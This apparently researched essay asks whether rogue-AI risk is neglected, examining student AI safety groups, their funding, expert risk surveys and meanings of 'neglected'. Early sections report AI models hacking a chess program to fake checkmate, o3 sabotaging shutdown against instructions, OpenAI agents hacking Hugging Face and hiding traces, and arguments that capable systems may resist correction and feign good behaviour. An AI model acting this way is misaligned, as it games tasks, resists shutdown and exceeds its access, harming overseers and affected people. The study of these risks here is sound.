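# Is rogue-AI risk neglected, and is neglectedness a good reason to work on it?

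## Rogue AI, AI safety and the search for the best cause

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and escapes their control. Some researchers think such a system could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and others find the idea far-fetched. Many students in university AI safety groups say they have reason to work on the risk because it is neglected, meaning roughly that few people work on it. This argument comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. One more person working on a large problem should achieve more if few others are working on it.

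### How an AI system could escape control

Policy documents usually use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence for governments, uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both the possibility that people passively cede control and the possibility that AI systems actively undermine the measures that hold them in check. Rogue AI is the active kind. If a town council lets software make all its decisions, it has given up much of its control, but the software has not gone rogue.

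The case for worry starts from how developers make modern AI systems. They train a system on huge amounts of data and then reward some outputs over others, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so it may not behave as they wanted. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a profile by a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, describes two ways this happens. One is specification gaming, where a system follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. When researchers told some models to win at chess, the models hacked the game program so that it declared checkmate. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to the wrong behaviour in other situations. An AI agent that had learned to win a simple video game had always passed a coin on the way. When the coin appeared off the shortest route,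 the agent went after it and sometimes lost.

A self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination in the sense that assuming so helps people predict what it will do. This use of "goal" implies nothing about whether a system has an inner life.

A system can reach almost any long-term goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more money and computing power. 80,000 Hours therefore expects that a capable system with unintended long-term goals may resist shutdown and retraining and try to gather resources. Such a system might also behave well while people could still correct it, in order to avoid correction. There is some laboratory evidence that AI systems resist shutdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even when it was explicitly told to allow them.

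The argument can fail at several points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: a system must be capable of undermining control, tend to use its capabilities that way, and run somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026, the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but were well short of the level needed. AI agents have improved a great deal since. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* recounts that later that year, a swarm of agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and tried to cover their tracks. That was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but not the lasting kind that the definition requires.

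### How likely researchers think it is

Nobody knows how likely the lasting kind is, and the people who study it disagree widely. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research on steering and controlling future systems at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that numbers of this sort have no proper basis. They argue this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in autumn 2026. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but there is no such record for extinction by AI. Past upheavals like the industrial revolution are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose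 control of it. Astronomers can work out the odds of a catastrophic asteroid strike partly from physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have only personal judgement to rely on, and expressing a vague intuition as a percentage makes it look like a measurement.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

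So the figures are uncertain, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor direct their objection at governments, which have to justify costly rules to the public. They allow that forecasts may be useful to private decision makers. A student choosing a career is one, and has to act on some guess.

Michael Vermeer, a technology and security specialist at the research organisation RAND, has a more direct reason for doubt. He and his colleagues studied three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate alteration of the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but they found that all three routes require human action and that anyone attempting one would have to overcome significant constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

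Surveys show the range of opinion better than any single voice, though their questions differ. In December 2024, AI Impacts polled AI researchers on the risk of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%, from 1,489 replies, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, so researchers with strong views may be overrepresented. In what appears to be the same survey, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, according to the essayist Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

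In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert estimate of 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. With no assumption about the pace, the expert median was 5%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate prediction, gave 2.4%, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. These estimates cover deaths from every AI cause, including people using AI to engineer a pathogen, so the panel's estimate for rogue AI alone would be lower.

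Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. These answers don't contradict the findings above, because the survey asked about researchers' biggest worries rather than how probable they thought each risk was. A researcher could worry more about misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

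The spread in risk estimates matters to the students' argument. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks a hundred times as much is at stake in the same research as someone who puts it at 0.1%, no matter how few people are doing it.

### AI safety and capabilities work

AI safety is broader than rogue AI. It covers all work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including harm that people cause on purpose. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will help a terrorist grow a pathogen works on AI safety but not on rogue AI, because the chatbot would be doing what its user wanted. A lawyer who drafts rules for reporting AI accidents may be working on both.

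Much of the harm that experts expect has little to do with rogue systems. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the danger of rogue AI very seriously, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that he thought human misuse was the higher risk for the next year or two (Prothom Alo, *Doomsday tech*). The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often named both AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as sources, followed by military systems.

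"AI safety is neglected" and "rogue AI is neglected" are different claims, though they are easy to confuse. If governments spent heavily on stopping chatbots from assisting terrorists, AI safety would become much less neglected, but rogue AI would remain almost as neglected as before. 80,000 Hours similarly cautions that not everyone it counts as working on major AI risks focuses on power-seeking AI.

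Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful or useful, and it is most of what AI companies do. It can be hard to tell whether a particular job is safety or capabilities work. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones that rate well. 80,000 Hours lists this among the technical approaches to safety, but it also makes models much better products, and companies use it on most leading models. Knowing the employer doesn't help much either, since Anthropic pays Hubinger to work on controlling future systems and other people to build them. A student who takes a job to reduce the risk, but in practice brings more powerful systems closer, could leave the world slightly worse off.

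### Comparing causes

Most people who give money or time to charity start from a problem they already care about, perhaps because a relative had a particular disease. Effective altruists try to choose which problem to work on, and they call a broad problem, such as malaria or rogue AI, a cause. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the movement's backers describe it as an "intellectual project" for using resources to benefit human lives as much as possible.

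Comparing causes means asking how much good a fixed resource, such as one career, would do in each. Effective altruists usually break that question into a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. The answers have led many of them to focus on AI, and 80,000 Hours has considered risks from AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Scientific American reports that critics think this preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This is a serious objection to putting AI risk first, but not really to the practice of ranking problems, because the critics are also comparing problems and asking which deserves more effort.

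### The tenth volunteer

The case for neglected causes depends on the distinction between average and marginal returns, which everyday talk about charity tends to skip. Suppose a food bank has ninety parcels to pack on a Saturday. Three volunteers could pack them all, but ten turn up. The average return is nine parcels per volunteer. The marginal return, which is what the next person or dollar adds, is zero because all ninety parcels would have gone out anyway. Someone deciding whether to fund the food bank at all might reasonably look at the average return, but someone deciding whether to spend Saturday there should look at the marginal return.

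If the tenth volunteer instead goes to a food bank across town that also has ninety parcels but only one volunteer, thirty more families get a parcel. This is a simple example of why neglected problems are attractive to work on.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened if you had not. It is close to marginal return, but it also accounts for how other people respond. Suppose three of the ten volunteers do all the packing, and one of them packs thirty parcels. If she had stayed home, one of the seven idle volunteers would have taken her place and the same ninety parcels would have gone out, so her counterfactual impact on the food bank was zero. Her total impact may be larger, because the person whose place she took is free to help somewhere else, and any good he does as a result also counts.

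Jobs work in much the same way. An employer who loses one applicant usually hires the next best, so the successful applicant's impact at work is the difference between what the two would achieve. That difference is tiny for some posts but makes up most of the job's impact for others, because nobody else suitable applied.

### Two separate questions

The students' claim raises the questions of whether rogue AI is neglected and, if it is, whether that would be a reason to choose it.

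A problem can be neglected and still be a poor choice. It may have few workers because there is little need for them, as with a food bank in a town where nobody goes hungry, or because nobody knows how to make progress on it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think it is virtually impossible to reduce the risk from power-seeking AI without stopping all AI development. If those people are right, another technical researcher would achieve little, even if hardly anyone else works on the problem.

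A crowded problem can also be a good choice. A city food bank might have sixty volunteers and enough parcels to keep eighty busy. A sixty-first volunteer would pack thirty parcels there, whereas an eleventh at the small food bank would have none to pack. So even if thousands of people were already working on rogue AI, a student might still do well to join them if enough useful work remained.

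## Why students come to see the risk as neglected

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that many leaders of university AI safety groups saw rogue AI as an urgent and neglected threat that might rival climate change in its ability to end human life. The article draws on interviews and gives no count of the leaders who thought so. Students have since given several reasons for the belief. Critics of the groups attribute it to rich donors paying to spread it.

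### The groups and who pays for them

A typical group runs a reading course for newcomers, often called a fellowship. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, describes the course at Georgia Tech in 2024–25. More than 160 students applied, and the group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Each cohort met for ninety minutes a week to discuss material from a course by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. After six weeks, students could apply to join research projects. In April 2026 Georgia Tech reported that the group's members had published 13 papers at top conferences in two years.

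In 2023 the Post found groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, though it also mentioned "dozens" of clubs that had received help from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. It paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and gave their groups up to $100,000 a year for expenses. The Post put Open Philanthropy's total spending on a pipeline of people to work on rogue AI at nearly half a billion dollars.

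In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that trains people for the field. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an earlier recommendation to grant Kairos $886,285 to advise and mentor groups. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos promised groups about as much money under the replacement scheme, Pathfinder, as they had received before. The terms for group leaders look less generous. In a later call for applicants, Topaz offered group expenses and mentoring to everyone but mentioned a personal stipend only for graduate students, so an undergraduate who leads a group today can probably get money for pizza and visiting speakers, but not a salary.

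In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving for two years. Only part of it will go to student groups, because it also pays for research mentoring, workshops and help for new organisations.

There are probably well over fifty groups worldwide, several times the number of campuses in the Post's report, though an exact count is hard to give. In autumn 2025 Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos, and by 2026 it was supporting more than 100 organisers a semester. Kairos doesn't fund every group, so the total is likely higher. AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, from mid-2026, counts groups at 37 of the top 100 American universities, which leaves most of them without one.

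### Headcounts and career advice

Many students first come across the claim that rogue-AI risk is neglected in something they read. The 80,000 Hours 2025 profile of power-seeking AI makes five main claims, the fifth of which is that work on the problem is "neglected and tractable". For years, advice of this kind also cited how few people worked on the problem. In the comments on a newsletter by Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, a reader recalled that in about 2021 the organisation used to say 200 people were working on these risks. A big secondary school can employ that many people. A student who has just heard that AI might kill everyone, and then hears that 200 people are trying to prevent it, needs little more persuading that the problem is neglected.

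Todd replied that the number had since grown into the thousands, though not the tens of thousands, for misalignment, meaning AI systems with goals their makers did not intend. The old figure is therefore too low by a factor of about ten or more. Reading lists and conversations can keep an outdated number circulating for years, although any estimate of how many students still believe it would be a guess.

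Some groups tell newcomers something slightly different, that AI risk gets too little discussion. In August 2026 the website of the Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, introduced AI risk as "An Under-Discussed Challenge", though the text under that heading says the field needs more researchers, policymakers and people who can connect them. The field may need them, but the heading is hard to defend. After the Hugging Face hack, Marketplace reported that worries about losing control of AI had burst into the national conversation. Even at Georgia Tech, where the students complain of neglect, an associate dean remarked in April on how much angst about AI there was in the news.

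### An empty campus

Other students conclude that the problem is neglected from what they see around them. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe founding a group at the University of British Columbia. They noticed that the university had a strong computer science programme but saw no AI safety community on campus or in the city. They found it difficult to interest academics, partly for lack of time and partly because few clearly shared their concerns. At Georgia Tech, Yixiong and Parv struggled to find research mentors because "no professors were actively interested in the topic".

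This experience is vivid, but it is a small sample. In 2023 a Stanford student could have concluded that hardly any academics worked on the problem, even though younger faculty members across the bay in Berkeley were researching it. Conditions on a campus also change. In 2023 Stanford planned a regular computer science course on the subject, and by the summer of 2025 the Georgia Tech group had faculty mentors for its research projects.

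A professor's lack of interest is also hard to interpret. A student who gets no reply to an email can't tell whether the professor has never heard the argument or has thought about it for an afternoon and found it weak. Student groups sometimes make it harder to find out. When Gabriel Mukobi founded Stanford's group in 2022, he wrote that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because some people thought the field disreputable. This may have been sensible for a new club, but it made members less likely to hear from academics who knew the subject and disagreed.

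### Markets and missing effort

Yixiong Hao, who co-directs the Georgia Tech group and co-wrote its retrospective, gave a more theoretical reason when he told Georgia Tech's news site that reducing AI risks is "systematically neglected by current market incentives". He doesn't explain why in the article, but the standard economic argument is that customers will pay a company for making its model more useful, while nearly all the benefit of spending the same money to make a global catastrophe slightly less likely goes to people who will never pay the company anything. A profit-seeking company will therefore spend less on preventing catastrophe than would be best for everyone.

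That is a good reason to expect companies to do too little. But it doesn't establish how many people work on rogue AI, because governments and philanthropists may fill some of the gap, and companies profit from some kinds of safety, since customers won't buy an agent that deletes their files. Hao runs the group because he thinks he can do little about the risk directly in the next three to five years and has "higher leverage in convincing smart people to work on neglected problems in AI safety".

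In a comment on the Kairos announcement, the leader of another university group argued that AI safety is more neglected than capabilities, so a programme that accidentally trains one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher is probably still worthwhile. The premise is very likely true, but it would also be true if a hundred thousand people worked on safety and a million on capabilities.

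Joseph Kostousov came across the problem in his last year of high school and founded the Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative at the start of the 2025–26 academic year. He told the University of Toronto's economics newsletter that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton were predicting a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. "It just felt like an urgent issue, and it's kind of neglected," he said. He seems to be reasoning that if the chance of everyone dying were really that high, people would treat it as an emergency, but they are going to lectures as usual.

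Kostousov is comparing the effort with what the danger seems to deserve, so his claim depends on the odds as well as on the number of people working on the problem. Hinton himself has called such odds a wild guess. Suppose two people agree that 3,000 people work on the problem. They could still disagree about whether it is neglected, because 3,000 is absurdly few if the risk is 15% but may be too many if it is one in a million.

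So the students use "neglected" to mean several things: that few people work on the problem, that people rarely discuss it, that markets underpay for it, that more goes into capabilities work, or that the effort falls short of the danger. Sometimes they also have different problems in mind. Kostousov is interested in loss of control, but the page for the University of Toronto's *Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative* gives, as an example of the group's work, preventing the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, which is an AI safety problem but not a rogue-AI one.

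### How widely members share the belief

These are the opinions of group leaders, and ordinary members may see things differently. At British Columbia, the leaders welcomed people with any concern about AI, from deepfakes to extinction. Members who wanted to talk about present-day risks then consistently outnumbered those who worried about extinction, and the founders describe a tug-of-war over what the group should discuss.

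The founders also surveyed participants anonymously at the first and seventh sessions of their introductory course. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing global catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The founders received 22 replies the first time and 16 the second, and found only a small difference between the two. This surprised Josh, who had believed that students put so little thought into their careers that strong arguments about AI risk might redirect many of them.

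The survey didn't ask whether the risk was neglected, and a student can accept that it is and still prefer another career. The sample is also tiny. If some of the six missing people had lost interest, as is likely, the second result would make the course look more persuasive than it was. The evidence that student leaders commonly believe rogue AI is neglected therefore comes from interviews, websites and their own posts. These sources are good evidence that some student leaders believe this, and of their reasons, but they can't show what percentage do.

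### The critics' explanation

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, is among the critics who think worry about rogue AI draws attention away from present harms. "The conversation is just hijacked," she told the Post. A critical essay for Brown University's Data Science Institute (2025) likewise says that the existential-risk part of AI safety has strong political and financial support. Meanwhile, federal cuts in the United States have hit the institutions that do much of the research on AI's effects on society. On this view, the students have it backwards, and present harms are the neglected problem.

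Critics say money is part of the reason intelligent students get this backwards. The Post describes grants, travel, sponsored workspaces and leadership roles for inexperienced graduates, which help create a close-knit community. Shazeda Ahmed, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, told the newspaper that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures built around swapping ideas, and that student leaders had a glut of resources from donor-funded organisations.

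In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and several colleagues argue that effective altruists and people who work on existential risk or AI safety have merged into one community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They look at four places where this happens: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, Ahmed goes further and describes a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency.

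Such a loop could sustain the belief that the risk is neglected. For example, someone on a forum might estimate that few people work on rogue AI. A career adviser repeats the estimate, a student group puts the advice on its syllabus, and a former member of the group writes the next forum post. The claim then seems to have four sources, although they all rest on the first estimate. This is an inference from Ahmed's account; she and her colleagues did not measure it.

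Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who has spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, worries about who checks the claims. He noticed that authors on the forums revise their posts in response to comments, which is a bit like peer review but without outside experts. "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out," he said. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder point, that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's baggage but may also have lost some of its strengths.

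Selection also matters, because most people who hear the case for AI safety at Georgia Tech don't stay, whether they are unconvinced or just busy. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of the people who take their introductory fellowship become engaged members, but that more than 90% of their organisers and engaged members had taken it. The people who stay become the organisers whom journalists interview, and they choose the readings for the next cohort.

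### How much recruitment explains

Selection seems to explain more than persuasion does. If the groups were very good at changing minds, the British Columbia survey should have shown a larger effect. In a 2023 survey that the AI Safety Seeding Initiative cites, people who worked on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers, but the survey asked only people who had ended up in the field. A group of thirty-two could be decisive for the two members who go into AI safety and make almost no difference to the rest.

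Money is a weaker explanation than it might seem from the $80,000 stipends, which went to leaders, while the typical member got a free dinner. Elsewhere in the field, acting on concern about AI can mean earning less. Matthew Khoriaty, whom Marketplace interviewed, turned down a software job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the salary. Status could also either encourage or discourage concern about AI, since Mukobi planned his group's outreach around the "reputational hazards" of the subject.

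Some students were also worried about rogue AI before most of the campus groups existed. When Edwards began helping to develop a course on human extinction in 2018, he expected students to be concerned about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. He soon found that some cared more about an AI that becomes as smart as humans and destroys them. Most of the campus groups in the Post's report had started only in the year and a half before it. Effective altruism had been recruiting at elite universities for longer, so these students may have got the idea from it, but nobody was paying them to run an AI safety club.

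Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the funder Open Philanthropy, told the Post he agreed that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response. But he thought they had the same root as the theoretical risks, which is that AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. The theoretical risks "were not garnering sufficient attention from others", he said, partly because people saw them as speculative. He compared them to pandemics, which Open Philanthropy had also worked on before the coronavirus, when many people regarded the danger as theoretical.

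If Levine is right, the critics have reversed cause and effect, and the money was a response to the neglect. Open Philanthropy began to prioritise the risk in 2016, when its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was little money or status to be had from working on it. That is a plausible history of the funder's decision, but it doesn't rule out the critics' account of students who joined in 2022, when the money was already there. Levine's point about a common root also complicates his own case, because if racist algorithms and rogue AI really are the same problem underneath, some of the people working on the former are helping with the latter, and rogue AI is less neglected than a count of safety researchers suggests.

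### Whether the origin counts against the belief

Even if the critics are right that students believe rogue AI is neglected because donors paid for clubs that told them so, the belief could still be true. If a restaurant owner pays a man to stand outside and announce that there are free tables, his announcement is weak evidence, but there may still be free tables, and anyone can check by looking through the window.

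The critics' account does weaken the students' agreement as evidence that rogue-AI risk is neglected. Agreement among fifty students would be strong evidence if each had gone through the staff lists of universities and AI companies and found that few people worked on rogue AI. But if all fifty read the same profile in the same six-week course, and the students who doubted it stopped coming, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the profile.

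How much this matters depends on which claim a student is making. A claim about headcount is like the restaurant, because people can count the researchers, and the answer doesn't depend on who first suggested counting. Kostousov's claim that the effort is too small for the danger is harder to check, because it rests on the odds of catastrophe, which nobody can look up. Students have to rely more on the community's judgement for that claim, so it matters much more if the community is insular and sceptics tend to leave.

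Outside experts can also be wrong about the danger. When the Post asked Edwards whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he said "Not happening", because there would be too many humans in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. About three years later, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. This suggests that humans are less firmly in the loop than he assumed, though it is very far from taking over the world's computers. By the end of the article, Edwards had softened a little, and thought there should be room to work on AI safety even though he saw climate change as the bigger threat.

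The donors' money also makes the problem a little less neglected with every researcher it helps into the field. If telling students how few people work on rogue AI succeeds in recruiting them, the claim will gradually become out of date. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes. Its research mentoring programme recently received 6,000 applications for one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Karnofsky's description may have been accurate in 2016, but a student who repeats it in 2026 needs newer numbers.

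## What "neglected" can mean

People who call a problem neglected may mean that it gets few resources, either in total or relative to its importance. They may mean that it gets fewer than it would in an ideal world, or fewer than some better-resourced field. Or they may mean that other people care about it less than they do. A problem can be neglected in some of these senses and not others, and only some of them help a student work out what one more person would achieve.

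### Few resources

The simplest way to judge neglect is to count the people or dollars going to a problem. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Neglectedness* defines it as the amount of resources a problem currently receives, but it also gives "uncrowdedness" as a synonym, so it must mean that problems with fewer resources are more neglected. The old claim that only 200 people work on AI risk is about neglect in this sense.

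The number of people working on a problem doesn't directly measure what a student could achieve by joining them. The important question is whether extra resources would fund promising work. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld, who researches AI and decision theory, says he thinks most people look at existing resources because these are easier to measure. If society already spends a lot on a problem, somebody has probably taken the best opportunities.

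Knowing that few people work on a problem is useful only alongside a separate judgement of how important the problem is. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Cause Prioritisation* uses the example of a campaign that ends 10% of all paper cuts to illustrate why the size of a problem matters. Hardly anybody works on preventing paper cuts, but the campaign would still do very little good.

### Few for its importance

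Some people include that judgement in the word's meaning, as Kostousov, the Toronto student, seems to have done when he called rogue AI "kind of neglected". In this sense paper cuts aren't neglected, even if few people work on them, because they hardly matter.

This usage has some merit. Ten million dollars might pay for every worthwhile project on a rare skin condition and make no visible difference to cancer research. The same spending therefore uses up the good opportunities in a small problem sooner than in a big one. Oesterheld notes that the curves of diminishing returns differ across problems in scale as well as shape.

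World peace is a harder case. If few people campaign for it relative to the number wars kill, it is badly neglected for its importance. But people may stay away because nobody knows of a campaign that would work, in which case the next campaigner will probably achieve nothing either.

A problem can also get little effort for reasons other than hopelessness. *Neglectedness is not enough* suggests that some problems stay neglected because they are already neglected. It is socially acceptable to spend a career failing to solve climate change, but much harder to do that with a problem few people take seriously. Karnofsky described AI risk in 2016 as work that brought little money or status, which fits this explanation. But the ratio of effort to importance would be just as low if the work were hopeless, so a student can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

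Including importance in the definition of "neglected" also makes it easy to count importance twice, and Oesterheld warns against double counting. Suppose one problem is ten times as important as another and has ten times as many people working on it. On a simple view, these differences cancel, and one more person would do as much good working on either problem. A student who judges neglect relative to importance will call the two problems equally neglected. If the student then picks the first because it is more important, they have counted its importance twice.

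People can also count existing effort twice. Water treatment prevents disease very effectively, but American utilities already treat the tap water, so another project there would prevent little. Someone might call the project intractable for that reason and then mark it down again because the field is crowded, although both judgments reflect the same work by the utilities.

### Less than in an ideal world

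Another common complaint is that a problem gets less attention or fewer resources than it should. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic cause selection* asks whether a cause already receives "adequate attention and resources". Levine's remark about insufficient attention and Hao's about market incentives are claims of the same kind.

The essay "Everything is neglected" objects that this is true of almost any cause a charity might take up. One of its examples is the complaint that stopping climate change would take $9.2 trillion a year while the world spends only $15 billion. A malaria charity could say something similar, because nobody should die for lack of a $3 bednet. According to the essay, charitable giving has stayed at around 2% of income for decades, so a charity that raises an extra dollar has usually taken it from another charity. Knowing that both get less than the ideal amount doesn't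 help a donor choose between them.

This is a good objection to using the claim to choose a charity, but a weaker one when the claim is about public policy. Companies and governments pay for a lot of AI safety work, and their money doesn't come out of the 2%. If Hao is right that markets underpay for safety, that may be a good reason for a government to fund research or make companies do more. But a student can choose only one career, and a shortfall in the world's total effort doesn't show that AI safety is the best choice.

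### Less than a richer field gets

Americans spend about $15 billion a year on ice cream, and almost any good cause looks underfunded next to that. The same essay uses this example to show that comparisons can be easy to make and uninformative. Clean energy looks underfunded next to university education and well funded next to farm animal welfare, so a fundraiser can pick whichever comparison supports their case.

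People who compare AI safety with capabilities work have a better reason for their choice, since capabilities work helps create the danger. If it moves much faster than safety work, the danger is probably greater. That affects how important the problem is, but it doesn't show that another safety researcher would achieve much, just as a surge in car sales doesn't show that a particular town needs another traffic engineer.

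The essay proposes comparing only the options that someone is really choosing between. A donor deciding between clean energy and climate work on food systems can use the fact that food systems work gets less funding. A student might compare rogue AI with preventing pandemics in the same way. But another student may be choosing between AI safety and a software job, as Khoriaty was when he turned down Amazon. For someone in that position, whether AI safety is more crowded than pandemic work may not matter at all.

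This is the most useful advice in the essay, but it is incomplete, because the less crowded of two real options is not always better. If a student wants to know where the next year of work would do more good, it's clearer to ask that directly and treat crowding as one piece of evidence.

### Less than you would give it

Other people may also neglect a problem because they value solving it less than you do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) that if you care about an outcome K times as much as society does, then, all else equal, you should expect resources spent on it to do K times as much good by your values as resources spent elsewhere.

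The note's main example is animal suffering. Someone who would spend ten times as much as the average person to prevent the same amount of it has a K of 10. In Christiano's model, every kind of spending has diminishing returns, and society divides its money so that the last dollar spent on each cause buys equal value by society's own standards. To most people, then, the last million dollars spent on hens seems as worthwhile as the last million spent on libraries. Someone who cares ten times as much as others about hens, but the same amount about libraries, will think the next million would do ten times as much good if spent on hens rather than libraries.

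The argument requires several conditions, including that society is almost willing to fund the project. If nobody else would consider a project, it may do no good, whatever your values.

It also makes more sense to compare a newcomer with the least concerned person who still thinks the problem is worth funding than with the average person. Suppose most people ignore fish, but a few devoted donors fund fish welfare. A newcomer who cares exactly as much as the least devoted of them gets no multiplier, because those donors have already funded the projects the newcomer would have found most attractive. Students who worry about rogue AI are partly in this position, since Coefficient Giving shares many of their concerns and has a lot more money.

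Some projects also trade one good against another. For example, a law might make AI somewhat safer but somewhat less profitable. If its costs and benefits nearly balance by ordinary values, few people will push for it, and someone who cares more about safety might seem to get an almost infinite return from lobbying. 80,000 Hours says the simple analysis fails in such cases, because other people with similar values are probably already pursuing the opportunity. The return may still be better than K, but the model can't be used to calculate it.

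K is even harder to work out for rogue AI, because much of the disagreement is about whether it will happen. If a student puts the risk at 10% and an official puts it at 0.1%, the student can't just claim a K of 100, because the official may be right. People also differ in what they value. Hardly anybody is indifferent to human extinction, but a student who cares about future generations as much as about the living will value preventing it more than most voters do.

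*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* recommends looking for causes that others underfund because of their values, rather than for underfunded causes in general. Funders may avoid a cause because they know something discouraging about it, and a count of resources doesn't show whether they avoid it for that reason or because their values differ. On this view, Christiano's sense of "neglected" can be a better guide than a headcount, provided that funders neglect the cause because of their values.

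"Everything is neglected" offers a rougher test, which is to look at who is at the edge of your moral concern. If you care about people at home and abroad, those abroad are probably more neglected, and if you also care about shrimp, they are probably more neglected still. The test works less well for rogue AI, which threatens people everybody cares about, though it may apply to future generations.

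### Wiebe's objection to the word

Michael Wiebe proposes dropping the word "neglected" and talking about crowdedness and importance separately. In everyday speech, "neglected" means improperly overlooked, so anyone who agrees that a problem is neglected has already accepted that it deserves more attention. "Uncrowded" doesn't imply this. A problem may be uncrowded because people have overlooked it or because it is intractable, and in the second case it doesn't deserve more effort.

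The students' argument supports his point. "Rogue AI is neglected, so more people should work on it" sounds almost undeniable. Replace "neglected" with "uncrowded", its usual technical definition, and the argument plainly needs something more, such as a reason to think that the danger is real and that researchers can reduce it. Under that definition the two versions should be equally persuasive, so readers who find the first one better are probably hearing the everyday meaning of "neglected".

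### Where the boundary falls

People who agree to measure neglectedness by counting resources still have to decide which resources belong to the problem. Oesterheld lists this choice among the complications, and for AI it can change the count by a factor of thousands.

AI as a whole is crowded. The AI Impacts survey on extinction risk went to about 15,000 researchers, who are only some of the people working on AI. AI safety is far smaller. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. Fewer still work on rogue AI, because some people in AI safety work on misuse or on general rules for AI. If half of the field worked on rogue AI, that would be the equivalent of about 550 full-time workers.

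Very few people work on some individual methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates between one and ten full-time equivalents for natural abstractions, which seeks a theory of how minds form concepts so that people can find and check the concepts inside an AI system. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI, has three. A student who joins that agenda enters a field of three people or of well over 15,000, depending on how broadly the field is defined.

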